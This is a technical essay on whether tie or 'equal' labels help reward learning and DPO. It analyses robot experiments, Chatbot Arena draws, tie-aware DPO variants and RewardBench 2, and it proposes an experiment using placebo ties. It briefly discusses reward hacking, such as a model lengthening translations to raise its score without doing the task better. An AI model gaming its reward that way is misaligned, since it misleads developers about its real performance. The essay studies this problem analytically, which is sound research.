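Suppose one robot brings a drink in 20 seconds but spills some of it, and another takes a minute but spills nothing. A person may answer "equal" because they can't weigh speed against tidiness. Philosophers distinguish this from true indifference with the *small-improvement argument*. If the two robots were exactly equal, making the quick one slightly quicker should make it the better choice. If the person still can't choose, the robots were not equal.

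However, a tie threshold can produce the same result. Suppose the person notices only differences greater than 1, and the quick robot is worth 0, the tidy one 0.8 and the improved quick one 1.2. The person prefers the improved quick robot to the original but considers both equal to the tidy one. All three robots are comparable, but the tidy one differs too little in value from either quick one for the person to notice.

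The improvement must be more than twice the threshold to rule out this explanation. An experimenter could improve the quick robot twice, checking each time that the person prefers the new version to the previous one. The final version is then more than two thresholds better than the original. The tidy robot is at most one threshold better, because the person called it equal to the original, so anyone who judges both robots on a single scale must prefer the quick one. If the person still can't choose, they probably aren't using a single scale, though the experimenter would have to repeat the questions to rule out a careless answer.

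A reward model has only one scale, so if it trains on the original answer as a tie, it learns to give the two robots the same return. It will then predict a preference for any improved version of either robot over the other, which the person may not have. Christiano and colleagues and Knox and colleagues both provided a separate button for "can't tell", which helps keep these answers out of the training data.

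### Careless answers and identical samples

Some people don't understand the task or don't pay attention. Knox and colleagues collected data from 143 people and removed 93 of them, 58 for doing badly on a test of the rules and 35 for at least once preferring to hit a sheep rather than avoid it. The sheep check catches careless strict preferences, but it would miss someone who pressed "same" every time.

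A modest number of careless ties shouldn't prevent a model with soft labels from learning. Suppose 10% of the answers to clear success-or-failure comparisons are careless ties and the rest are correct. The average label is then 0.95, and the loss is lowest when the predicted return for the success is 2.9 higher than for the failure. The squared tie loss is more vulnerable to careless ties because it pushes the two predicted returns together more strongly when they are further apart, and they are likely to be furthest apart for a success and a failure.

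People can also state a preference between identical options. In consumer tests where food scientists serve two identical samples, many tasters choose one even when they have a "no preference" option. A stated preference therefore doesn't prove that a person perceived a difference.

The same check would be easy with robots, because an experimenter could show the same clip twice. The share of "equal" answers would help set the choice model's tie parameter, which researchers often assume. A few pairs with an obvious winner would show how often people carelessly answer "equal".

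### Where human and simulated labels diverge

In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) compared human and simulated labels for a simulated two-legged body that had to stand, walk or run. In each of ten rounds, 50 people judged each of 200 pairs, and the most common answer became the label. People could call a tie or answer "cannot tell", and the researchers discarded pairs where "cannot tell" won. The simulated teacher called a tie only if the two returns were exactly equal.

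Both teachers judged the same clips in the first round, when the agent's movements were still mostly random. Only the crowd called any ties. The table shows the agents' scores relative to an agent trained on the true reward, averaged over ten seeds.

| Task | Human labels, after the first round | Simulated labels, after the first round | Human labels, after the last round | Simulated labels, after the last round |
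|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Human labels did better than simulated labels after the first round but worse after the last. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that the ties in the human labels explain their early lead. This is plausible because strict preferences between very poor clips may do harm, as they perhaps did in Lee and colleagues' experiment with the four-legged robot.

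But the two sets of labels also differed in other ways. In the first round they matched on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. The simulated teacher called no ties, so every human tie was a mismatch, and ties can't have made up more than 29%, 25% and 42% of the human labels. The share of ties was similar across the tasks, which suggests it was about a quarter or less in each. Other mismatches were strict preferences in opposite directions, and these could also have helped the crowd. The early lead was also short-lived, and averaged over all the training up to the last round, the two kinds of label produced almost the same scores.

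Ties don't easily explain why human labels did worse at the end. The gap was largest for standing, where the crowd called fewer ties as training went on. For walking and running, ties were about as common as strict preferences in the last round, yet the gap was smaller.

The meaning of a tie probably changed during training. In the first round, the crowd was mostly comparing failures. By the last round the agents had improved a lot, so more ties may have been between two acceptable attempts. The agent trained on human labels for walking learned to run instead, with both feet leaving the ground. People who wanted to see the body move forward without falling might call two clips of this running equal, even if the task's reward function gave them different scores.

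Agreement between people was not a reliable sign of useful data either. When Metcalf and colleagues trained on the 100 first-round pairs with the most agreement, the walking agent scored 0.56, compared with 0.87 for 100 random pairs and 0.49 for the 100 pairs with the least agreement. For running, training on the pairs with the most agreement worked slightly better than training on random ones. Removing every pair that people disagree on may therefore remove useful information, although the researchers didn't test ties separately.

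### Draws between language models

People often declare a draw when they compare language models. On Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models, a user puts a question to two anonymous models and chooses the better answer or declares a draw. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines three sets of these comparisons: 106,000 with text questions, 24,000 with models that search for information and 30,000 with models that can process images. Between 30% and 40% of each set were draws.

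Ranking systems usually treat a draw as evidence that the two models are equally able. In the Elo system, a player rated 1,200 should score 0.76 on average against one rated 1,000, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. A draw is below that average, so if a win between equals is worth 16 points, the stronger player loses about 8 points to the weaker one.

Tang and colleagues tested whether this adjustment makes ratings more accurate. They went through the comparisons in order, predicting each result from the current ratings before updating the ratings. They then repeated the process without updating after draws, but still predicted the draws. As a control, they skipped the same number of updates at random.

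| Rating system | Change in accuracy when ignoring draws | Change when skipping random updates |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | +3.0% | −0.1% |
| Bradley-Terry | +1.1% | −0.1% |
| Glicko-2 | +0.7% | −0.1% |
| TrueSkill | +0.5% | 0.0% |

Ignoring draws improved the predictions on average for all four systems, and 18 of 23 individual comparisons were statistically significant. The gains are small, and the percentages given for them are relative. Elo improved most on questions with images, from 42.8% to 45.1% correct. The control shows that the gains didn't come simply from making fewer updates.

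To find out what causes draws, the researchers had the language model GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 text questions for difficulty and subjectivity on a scale from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. If 35% of other comparisons end in a draw, for instance, a ratio of 1.37 means 48% of comparisons on the easiest questions do. The difference in rating between the two models being compared mattered much less, and draws became slightly less likely only when that difference was in the top tenth.

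Tang and colleagues suggest that many draws happen because both models answer an easy question well. They didn't check whether the answers were correct, but an example shows how this could happen. Suppose a strong model answers an easy question correctly 99% of the time and a weak one 95% of the time, and users call a draw whenever both are right or both are wrong. About 94% of comparisons end in a draw, and both models are right in almost all of these. If the strong model answers a hard question correctly 60% of the time and the weak one 10%, then 42% of comparisons end in a draw, but both models are right in only one in seven of these.

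Both models almost always get the easy question right, so a draw on it probably means that both answers were correct, and it is little help in judging which model is better. On the hard question, a draw more often means that both models failed.

These results concern the ratings of whole models, whereas a reward model scores individual answers. If two models both answer a simple sum correctly, their answers should get the same reward, but this doesn't show that the models are equally good at mathematics. Ignoring draws can therefore improve a ranking of models even if a reward model would benefit from them. However, a reward model could not learn from the draw alone that both answers were correct.

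## Do ties help when training language models?

Ties can keep a language model close to its starting point without reducing quality much, as long as the loss function treats them as ties rather than wins. There is much less evidence that they help a model learn which answers are correct.

### What developers do with ties

Developers often train on strict preferences alone, as Meta did for Llama 3 in 2024. The developers of Qwen2, an open model from the same year, avoided ties earlier, when choosing which responses to pair. Chen and colleagues describe how the model wrote several responses to each prompt and a reward model picked the best and the worst as a training pair, leaving out the responses in between.

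Open research was still leaving out ties in 2025. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on pairs with one chosen and one rejected response, using the standard Bradley-Terry loss. Chen and colleagues described discarding ties as common practice in the 2025 version of their paper.

Preference data sets often have no ties to discard. In 2024, Chen and colleagues knew of no substantial preference data set in which annotators had marked ties, and noted that the guidelines for annotators usually rule ties out. Pairs that look like ties are still easy to find. Liu, Ge and Zhu give an example from HH-RLHF, a set of conversations that Anthropic published. A user wants to buy a suit and doesn't know where to start. One response asks about the price range, and the other asks for the user's measurements. The data set records a winner, but ten reward models trained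 on it gave the two responses almost exactly the same score on average.

### Direct preference optimisation

Many developers also do without a separate reward model. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a method from 2023, adjusts the language model itself to fit the comparisons. It treats the change in a response's probability as that response's reward:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

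Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model gives to response $y$, and $\beta$ sets the scale of the rewards. $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability under the *reference model*, a frozen copy of the model from before this training. If training triples the probability of one response and leaves another's unchanged, the gap between their rewards is $\beta \log 3$, about $1.1\beta$. DPO puts this gap into the same cross-entropy loss that trains a reward model.

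A model that moves far from its starting point may learn to exploit flaws in the labels. Researchers therefore track its *KL divergence* from the reference model, which measures how differently the two models distribute probability over responses and is zero when they are identical. A larger $\beta$ usually keeps the divergence low, because a smaller change in probability then produces the same gap.

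### Translations and summaries

Chen and colleagues tested ties on three tasks: translation from Chinese, translation from French, and summaries of online posts. For the translation tasks, a model with 7 billion parameters produced 32 translations of each sentence. BLEURT, a program that compares a translation with a human one, scored each translation. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. This produced about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese and 800 for French.

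The summaries came from a data set in which every pair already had a winner. Chen and colleagues trained a model on all the pairs and then, for each post, treated the pair with the smallest predicted gap as a tie. This turned about 15% of the pairs into ties.

They compared four kinds of training. Two used plain DPO, one on the clear pairs alone and the other on all the pairs. When plain DPO learned from all the pairs, each tie was labelled as a win for the translation with the slightly higher score or for the summary that the data set named as the winner. The other two were variants of DPO that learned from all the pairs and treated ties as ties, using Rao and Kupper's model or Davidson's instead of Bradley-Terry.

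The table shows the best score each method reached over a range of values of $\beta$, with the KL divergence in brackets. The translation scores are BLEURT scores. The last column is the percentage of 256 comparisons in which an automatic judge preferred the model's summary to a human's.

| Training | Chinese | French | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.6 (0) | 74.8 (0) | 37.5 (0) |
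| Plain DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 (29) | 76.5 (11) | 71.5 (57) |
| Plain DPO, ties as wins | 66.6 (18) | 76.4 (9) | 69.5 (71) |
| Rao-Kupper variant | 67.1 (12) | 76.6 (13) | 68.0 (12) |
| Davidson variant | 67.1 (13) | 76.6 (10) | 71.5 (54) |

The table leaves out one plain DPO run on Chinese, which scored 67.7 by producing repetitive translations three times as long as the human ones.

Labelling ties as wins slightly lowered the best score on all three tasks. On Chinese the loss was half a point, where training had added 5.5. On the summaries it was five comparisons out of 256, and Chen and colleagues used a single random seed, so that difference alone could be chance. But on both sets of summaries, plain DPO also did worse with the ties at all six values of $\beta$ they tried.

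Which summary those labels favoured seems to have mattered very little. When Chen and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in every tied pair, plain DPO's win rate rose from 58.6% to 60.9%, a difference of six summaries. At the same $\beta$, the Rao-Kupper variant won 68.0% of its comparisons and the Davidson variant 68.8%. The harm therefore came from training the model to separate the tied responses, whichever one the label favoured.

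Treating ties as ties avoided most of this loss. On Chinese, both variants matched plain DPO trained on clear pairs, with less than half the divergence. On the summaries, the Rao-Kupper variant won 68.0% of comparisons at a divergence of 12, while plain DPO won 63.7% at a divergence of 10 and 62.5% at 27 when trained on clear pairs.

However, a low divergence doesn't guarantee a good model. On French, the Rao-Kupper variant with $\beta = 1.2$ wrote translations 1.57 times as long as the human ones, and its score on COMET, a second automatic measure, fell from the starting model's 85.4 to 84.8. Plain DPO, trained on clear pairs with the same $\beta$, had the same divergence, 11.8, but its translations were of normal length and scored 86.5. Chen and colleagues suggest that training on ties with their variants can cure this kind of *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score without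 doing the task better, but in this case the variant had the problem and plain DPO didn't.

### Ties or a different loss for wins?

The variants also push the two responses in a clear pair further apart than plain DPO does. On clear pairs, the Rao-Kupper loss is identical to the loss of DPO with an offset, an existing method that doesn't use ties. Chen and colleagues did not train either variant on the clear pairs alone, so their results don't show how much of the benefit came from the ties.

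Changing how training treats wins may be enough to improve a model, even without tie labels. Liu, Ge and Zhu added an offset to DPO that should correct for ties that annotators had to break at random, and trained on HH-RLHF, which contains no tie labels. A small model's accuracy on held-out preferences rose from 53.3% to 60.4%. All four reported accuracies are whole multiples of 1/240, which suggests that the test used only 240 pairs. If so, the rise is about 1.6 standard errors. With a larger model, one AI judge preferred the corrected version to plain DPO in 55.8% of the comparisons it decided, and another judge did so in 53.7%.

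### Why ties hold a model in place

Suppose annotators prefer response $A$ to response $B$ with probability $\gamma$. If DPO fitted this probability perfectly, the odds between the two responses would become

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

When 90% of annotators prefer $A$, the term in brackets is 9. Training multiplies the odds by 9 if $\beta = 1$, and by 81 if $\beta = 0.5$. For a tie, $\gamma$ is 0.5 and the term in brackets is 1, so the odds stay the same for any $\beta$. If the starting model was three times as likely to write $A$ as $B$, the ideal trained model still is. Chen and colleagues use this result to explain why ties act as *regularisation*, which keeps a model from changing too much to fit its data.

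A tie restrains only the odds between two responses, so two tied bad translations can both become less likely, as long as their probabilities fall by the same factor.

The same result holds whether both answers are correct or both are wrong, because the formula doesn't include answer quality. A lower divergence therefore doesn't show that the model has learned what a good answer is.

Ties also affect early training less in DPO than in ordinary reward learning, where random initial weights already create false differences between tied responses. DPO starts with the model equal to its reference, so all responses have the same implicit reward, and a loss that pushes tied responses toward equal rewards has zero gradient. Ties affect training only after strict preferences have changed the model and created reward differences between responses that should be equal.

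Ties can still be useful. For example, if the winners in the clear pairs happen to be longer than the losers, DPO may train the model to write longer translations. Ties between long and short translations of the same quality would reduce this effect without preventing the model from becoming more accurate, whereas a general limit on divergence would restrict both changes.

Labelling ties as wins has the same effect, but weaker. If the model can't predict which of two similar translations has the higher score, the labels are effectively random and on average pull the gap towards zero. During training on Chinese, the gaps on tied pairs stayed near zero, and the gaps on clear pairs grew less than they did without the ties.

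Ties did not reduce the divergence in every comparison, though. The table shows the divergence at $\beta = 0.3$, where results are available for all methods and tasks.

| Training | Chinese | French | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO, clear pairs only | 63 | 31 | 10 |
| Plain DPO, ties as wins | 26 | 26 | 5 |
| Rao-Kupper variant | 20 | 16 | 12 |
| Davidson variant | 39 | 20 | 22 |

On the summaries, both variants moved further from the starting model than plain DPO did on clear pairs, probably because they respond more strongly to wins. At a gap of 4, a clear preference exerts a widening pull of 0.02 under plain DPO, 0.05 under the Rao-Kupper variant and 0.12 under the Davidson variant. Ties can outweigh this extra pull when they make up half the pairs, as in the translation data, but may not when they make up only 15%.

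### Could the trained models recognise a tie?

If ties only restrained the model in general, they would shrink all gaps alike. A model that learned something specific from them would shrink the gaps between equal responses more than the others. Chen and colleagues tested their models on 3,980 clear pairs and 3,980 tied pairs of Chinese translations held out from training. For each gap, they predicted the most probable outcome under one of the two tie models. Under Rao and Kupper's model, that is a tie whenever the gap is smaller than about 0.85.

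The table gives the results at $\beta = 0.1$. The last row uses Davidson's model to turn gaps into predictions, and the others use Rao and Kupper's. The spread is the standard deviation of the gaps.

| Training | Clear pairs correct | Tied pairs correct | Average gap on clear pairs | Spread of gaps on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 8.2 | 13.2 |
| Plain DPO, ties as wins | 72.0% | 62.1% | 2.4 | 4.8 |
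| Rao-Kupper variant | 74.5% | 71.7% | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Davidson variant | 79.6% | 67.9% | 4.6 | 2.0 |

The model trained only on clear pairs was overconfident. It usually predicted a strong preference between two translations that BLEURT rated almost equally. The variants identified far more of the ties but were less accurate on clear pairs.

These percentages partly reflect the scale of the gaps, because a model with small gaps predicts more ties. Dividing the average gap on clear pairs by the spread on tied pairs removes the effect of scale. This ratio is 0.6 for plain DPO trained on clear pairs, 0.5 when ties count as wins, 2.2 for the Rao-Kupper variant and 2.3 for the Davidson variant. The variants therefore did more than shrink every gap by the same factor, which would have left the ratio at 0.6.

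This is the strongest evidence from these experiments that a language model can learn more from ties than just to stay unchanged. But it measures how well the model fits its teacher, BLEURT. The test was also easier than judging ordinary pairs. Each sentence had 32 versions, which form 496 possible pairs, and the test used only the closest pair and the pair furthest apart.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues reported that their variants outperform plain DPO in mathematical reasoning as well as translation. Mathematics is closer to task completion than translation is, because a solution has a right or wrong answer. Showing that the ties helped would still require comparing each variant with a version trained without them.

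### When language models label the ties

Liu, Ge and Zhu wanted to train on ties labeled by people but had none, which they name as the main limitation of their work. Instead, they asked two language models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B, whether the two responses in each HH-RLHF pair were equally good. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama labeled 847 (0.5%) as ties and Qwen labeled 3,553 (about 2%). Both rates are far below the 30% to 40% of draws among users of Chatbot Arena.

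There were so few ties that they would hardly have affected training on the whole data set, so Liu, Ge and Zhu built smaller sets with different shares of ties and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on each. They compared plain DPO with a version based on Rao and Kupper's model. To reduce bias, they used one language model to label the ties and another to judge the trained models' responses.

The version with ties beat plain DPO more often as the share of ties in the data rose. It won at every share above 20% when Llama labelled the ties and Qwen judged. The results were slightly weaker when the two models swapped roles, perhaps because Qwen had labelled too many pairs as ties. When the data contained only ties, the version with ties had a win rate well above 50%. Liu, Ge and Zhu conclude that ties improve the reward model.

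The result with only ties can't support that conclusion. Every gap is zero at the start of DPO, and the loss on a tie is lowest when the gap is zero, so training on ties alone should leave the model almost unchanged. The comparison was therefore between the starting model and a model that plain DPO had trained to separate equally good responses. The result suggests that forcing a choice on ties does harm, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' results on summaries.

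The harm ties do to plain DPO may also explain the upward trend. As the share of ties rose, more of plain DPO's training came from pairs with no clear winner. The data sets also shrank. If Llama's 847 ties make up 20% of the data, that set has about 4,200 pairs, while a set of only ties has 847. Most developers are choosing whether to use ties or remove them, and an improvement over plain DPO on the same data doesn't establish an improvement over plain DPO with the ties removed.

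Liu, Ge and Zhu also ran a simulation with a known true reward and a teacher who followed Rao and Kupper's model. One reward model learned from the ties, and the other learned from data in which a coin toss replaced each tie. The first estimated the gaps in true reward more accurately, by an average of 0.021 when ties were least common and 0.035 when they were most common. Their theory predicts this result, and the simulation's conditions matched the theory's assumptions.

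### Degrees of preference

Finer rating scales can reduce label noise, as *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* argues, but people use these scales inconsistently. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) instead ask which of two preferences is stronger. The reward gap for the weaker preference then becomes the minimum gap for the stronger one, much as in Feng and colleagues' questions about which pair of robots is easier to tell apart.

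Chittepu and colleagues tested this on UltraFeedback, a data set of responses scored by language models, and used the score differences to simulate the new labels. When they compared every preference with two weaker ones, a 3-billion-parameter model predicted held-out preferences about 8 percentage points more accurately than the best earlier method. The gain came from weak preferences, and the model became less accurate on strong ones. Choosing the comparisons at random gave strong preferences more influence, which lowered the accuracy but helped the quality of the model's own responses.

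This gives some support to developers who focus on clear pairs, since improving accuracy on near-ties can reduce accuracy on the differences that matter most. It is not evidence against tie labels, because the method trains the model to separate nearly equal responses, and a tie label would remove the need to do so.

### Do reward models score equal successes equally?

None of these language-model experiments tested whether a reward model treats two correct answers alike and still prefers both to a wrong one. RewardBench 2, a set of 1,865 prompts for evaluating reward models, tests this with a subset of 102 prompts called Ties. One of these prompts asks for a colour of the rainbow. It has seven correct answers, and a good reward model should have no strong preference among them.

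Malik and colleagues score this subset by a weighted combination of two conditions. Write $C$ for the scores of the correct answers and $W$ for the scores of the wrong ones. The first condition is that every correct answer beats every wrong one:

$$\min C > \max W.$$

The second is that the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones:

$$\min C - \max W > \max C - \min C.$$

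Suppose a model scores "red" at 5, "green" at 4.6, "blue" at 4 and "brown" at 3.5. It meets the first condition because blue, the lowest-scoring correct answer, still scores above brown. It fails the second because blue scores only 0.5 above brown, while red scores 1 above blue. If brown scored 2, the model would meet both.

Together, the two conditions come close to testing whether a model treats equally successful answers as equal. The first rules out the constant and reversed rewards that ties alone would allow. The second catches a model that distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones but also scores some correct answers much higher than others for arbitrary reasons.

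Such preferences matter when a developer trains a language model on the reward. At the optimum of the usual training objective, a reward difference of $d$ multiplies the odds between two answers by $e^{d/\beta}$. Malik and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05 in their reinforcement learning experiments. With that setting, if "red" scored 0.2 above "green", full training would multiply the model's odds of choosing red over green by about 55. The model would still be correct, but it would almost always give the same answer.

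The table shows some of the 2025 results, which include reward models and general language models acting as judges.

| Model | Ties | Average over all six subsets |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit, Llama 3.1 70B | 90.6 | 80.5 |
| Allen Institute reward model, 70B | 88.3 | 76.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 83.7 | 76.5 |
| Skywork Reward V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.1 | 79.5 |
| Allen Institute reward model, 8B | 76.4 | 72.8 |
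| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.2 | 75.4 |

With 102 prompts, the standard error of a score near 80 is roughly 4 points, so the top two models' scores are not clearly different. The best model overall, from Skywork, scored about 9 points below the leader on Ties.

The two models from the Allen Institute for AI are the most relevant here because they learned from chosen and rejected responses without tie labels. The larger one still scored 88.3, so a capable model can learn to give similar scores to equally successful responses from strict preferences alone, probably because it has already learned which answers are correct.

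Tie labels might help weaker reward models more than stronger ones. Ties between correct answers would directly limit the spread in their scores, which strict preferences for correct answers over wrong ones don't do. In Chen and colleagues' variants, training on ties greatly reduced the spread between equal translations relative to the gaps on clear pairs. But none of these studies trained a reward model on ties and then measured its score on the Ties subset.

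A better Ties score would not necessarily lead to more correct answers. Malik and colleagues also used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses to each prompt in seven other benchmarks. The average RewardBench 2 score had a correlation of 0.87 with success at this task, but the Ties score predicted success less well. They explain that the other benchmarks don't directly test the skill that Ties measures. Another likely reason is that a large spread in scores among the correct answers does no harm when a developer keeps only the top response, because that response is still correct.

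The subset also covers only ties between successes. Its scoring doesn't limit how far apart wrong answers can be rated, so a model could strongly prefer one wrong colour to another and still get full marks. In the robot experiments, ties between failures seemed to help most.

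## What experiment would separate information from other causes of improvement?

The clearest test would train two reward models on the same strict preferences, then give one real ties and the other an equal number of placebo ties. A *placebo tie* is a pair of clips that the experimenter picks at random and labels equal without checking their rewards. Training pulls the two predicted returns together, as it does for a real tie, but the label contains no judgement from the teacher. If placebo ties help as much as real ones, the improvement can't come from the teacher's judgement.

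None of the experiments on ties described so far had this control. A complete test also needs other comparisons, because a gain from ties has at least six alternative explanations.

### Rival explanations

- Ties shrink the gaps between predicted returns. A reward model with few strict preferences can overfit them, and any penalty on large gaps might prevent this. This would be regularisation, not information.
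- Keeping ties leaves more labels for the same number of questions. If a teacher answers 400 questions and calls 240 ties, discarding the ties leaves only 160 labels.
- An "equal" button prevents misleading guesses, even if the developer then discards the ties.
- The method that uses ties may also use a different loss function, which can change how much the strict preferences count.
- A flatter reward may make the agent explore more. It could then find the goal by luck, although the reward model is no better at recognising it.
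- A simulated teacher may reveal more about the true reward than a person could. Lee and colleagues set their teacher's tie threshold from the agent's true average return, so its sensitivity always suits the agent's current level.

Experiments on related methods show how large such effects can be. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable graders in language-model training, describes a test in which random rewards served as a placebo. They raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 21.4 percentage points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Without the random condition, the whole 29.1-point gain would have seemed to come from the rewards being correct.

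Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo 2 models, and sometimes made them worse, so the result of a placebo test on one model or task may not apply to another. Researchers still disagree about why random rewards improved Qwen. Some suggest it had seen the problems before. Given 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model.

Wrong labels can also improve a robot's performance. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), a simulated robot learned to open a door using a sparse reward for success and an extra reward learned from preferences. The researchers deliberately reversed some or all of the preferences. Even when every preference was wrong, the robot outperformed one that had only the sparse reward, although it tended to do worse early in training. An agent's success is therefore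 weak evidence that its labels were informative.

*Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) trained policies directly on a vision-language model's answers for tasks such as opening a drawer. With all other settings fixed, leaving out ties consistently improved performance. The researchers suggest that ambiguous labels added uncertainty, and they found that about 20% to 30% of the model's labels were wrong. A placebo condition would help show whether these particular ties were harmful or whether pulling any pairs together would have done the same damage.

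### Six ways to train on the same answers

Suppose a teacher judges 1,000 pairs of clips and gives 400 strict preferences and 600 ties. The experimenter can train six kinds of reward model from this record, one for each *arm* of the experiment. All six use the same 400 strict preferences.

| Arm | What happens to the 600 ties |
|---|---|
| Discard | The reward model never sees them |
| Forced choice | A coin toss picks a winner in each pair |
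| Soft label | Each tie becomes a label of 0.5 |
| Tie loss | Training penalises the squared gap between the two predicted returns |
| Placebo ties | The software shuffles the clips into 600 new pairs, then applies the tie loss |
| Marked ties | Training uses the tie loss and the teacher's note that both clips failed or both succeeded |

The coin toss imitates a person's guess, because a program forced to choose would use differences in true return that no person could see.

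Strict preferences must also have the same weight in every arm. The experimenter should average their loss separately and give it a weight of 1, so that adding 600 ties doesn't dilute it. Every arm should have the same number of training steps.

| Rival explanation | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
| Smaller reward gaps | Tie loss against placebo ties |
| More labels | Tie loss against placebo ties, which are equal in number |
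| Fewer misleading choices | Discard against forced choice |
| Different loss function | Soft label against tie loss |
| More exploration | Training on fixed clips against training with an agent that explores |
| A teacher who reveals too much | A moving threshold against a fixed one, then against human answers |

Another version of the discard arm would measure how much ties are worth to someone paying for labels. The teacher would answer new questions until the reward model had 1,000 strict preferences, which would take 2,500 questions at the same rate of ties. If this arm did only slightly better than the tie loss with 1,000 questions, keeping ties would be worth almost as much as paying for 1,500 more answers.

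The arm with marked ties measures how much it helps to know whether two equal clips are both good or both bad. If 300 ties carry each mark, the teacher has identified 600 successful clips and 600 failed ones, which the software can pair off to add 600 strict preferences for success. This arm should do best because it has more information. If its lead is large, developers should ask one more question after every tie.

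With the marks, one can also train on just the 300 ties between failures or just the 300 between successes. Nobody has compared equal numbers of the two.

### Why the placebo needs plenty of successes

Placebo ties are a useful control only if many of them are wrong. On Point_mass_easy, the simulated teacher called more than 95% of pairs equal, so labelling a random pair equal would be correct more than 95% of the time, and the placebo would contain nearly all the information in the real ties.

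Suppose a share $p$ of the clips are successes. Let $D$ be the gap between the average predicted return of successes and that of failures, and let $V$ be the average variance of the predictions among clips with the same outcome. For two clips picked at random, the expected squared gap is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R_1-R_2)^2\big] = 2V + 2p(1-p)D^2.$$

The term with $V$ penalises differences between clips that share an outcome, and the term with $D$ penalises the difference between success and failure. Placebo ties penalise both kinds of difference, but real ties penalise only the first if the teacher never calls a success and a failure equal.

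The penalty on the gap between success and failure is $0.5D^2$ when half the clips are successes, but only $0.095D^2$ when 5% are. At 5%, the two kinds of tie have nearly the same effect on training, so the main experiment should use about as many successes as failures. A second set of clips with few successes would be closer to early training, but its placebo would be a weaker control.

Wrong ties can also do harm, so real ties might beat placebo ties without being useful. The experimenter should compare both with discarding ties. Tuning the weight of the tie loss separately for real and placebo ties also helps, using clips that aren't in the final test. If the weight can be zero, a tuned placebo shouldn't do much worse than discarding ties.

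### Fixed clips before exploring agents

A better agent produces more informative clips, so a small difference between two arms can grow during ordinary training. Nobody can tell afterwards whether the difference began with the reward model or with a lucky discovery. The first stage should therefore use a fixed set of recorded clips.

This stage also allows a fixed tie threshold. In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), clips last 25 steps and each step earns between 0 and 10 points. The simulated teacher labels two clips a tie if their returns differ by less than 12.5, which is 5% of the highest possible return. This threshold doesn't depend on any agent's performance, so it removes one advantage that simulated teachers have over people.

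The second stage trains policies, and three steps would separate the possible causes of a gain:

1. An agent learns only from the recorded experience, using each reward model's predictions. It can't explore, so exploration can't explain a difference.
2. A new agent explores the environment while the reward model stays frozen.
3. The full loop runs, with new clips and new answers as the agent improves.

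If ties help only when the agent can explore, exploration is probably involved. If they help only in the full loop, the benefit may come from the new clips that a better agent produces.

Learning from recorded experience can give misleading results if the recordings are too good. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) replaced every reward in several standard data sets with zero or with the average reward. Agents trained only on expert data still performed well, because imitating the recordings was enough. Performance fell significantly where the recordings were random or covered many goals. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) concludes that most existing tasks based on recorded experience are unsuitable for studying reward learning.

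Before collecting any preferences, the experimenter can check whether the data set is suitable for this experiment. *Listwise Reward Estimation* trains agents on three wrong rewards: zero everywhere, random values, and the true reward with its sign reversed. If an agent does nearly as well with these as with the true reward, the data set can't show whether ties improved the reward model.

### Ranking success above failure

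The main outcome of the first stage should be the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model scores a success above a failure, with equal scores counted as half. A perfect model gets 100%, a constant reward gets 50% and a reversed reward gets 0%, so this measure detects both false solutions that ties alone allow. It also doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. Halving every predicted return leaves the ranking unchanged, so ties can't raise the measure merely by shrinking the gaps.

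The 200 successes and 200 failures make 40,000 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent because each clip appears in 200 of them. At a score near 85%, the standard error from the choice of clips would be roughly 2 percentage points. Comparing all the arms on the same clips cancels much of this error.

The held-out clips should include slow successes and fast failures, so that a model that rewards only speed can't pass the test.

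A reward model with a perfect ranking may still give no credit for progress toward the goal, so an agent trained on it could fail. Agents can also improve when the reward model's accuracy barely changes. In control tasks with simulated preferences, *ResponseRank* (2025) trained reward models on a fixed dataset and then used them to train agents. The new method's agents did better than those of a standard Bradley-Terry model, although the reward models predicted preferences with similar accuracy. The researchers suspect that the new rewards gave the agents better guidance.

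The main outcome of the second stage should therefore be the success rate of the finished policy. Each policy needs enough attempts to estimate that rate precisely. If a policy succeeds half the time, 20 attempts give a standard error of 11 percentage points and 100 attempts give 5. More attempts make the estimate for one policy more precise, but they don't show how much the success rate would vary between training runs.

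### A human arm

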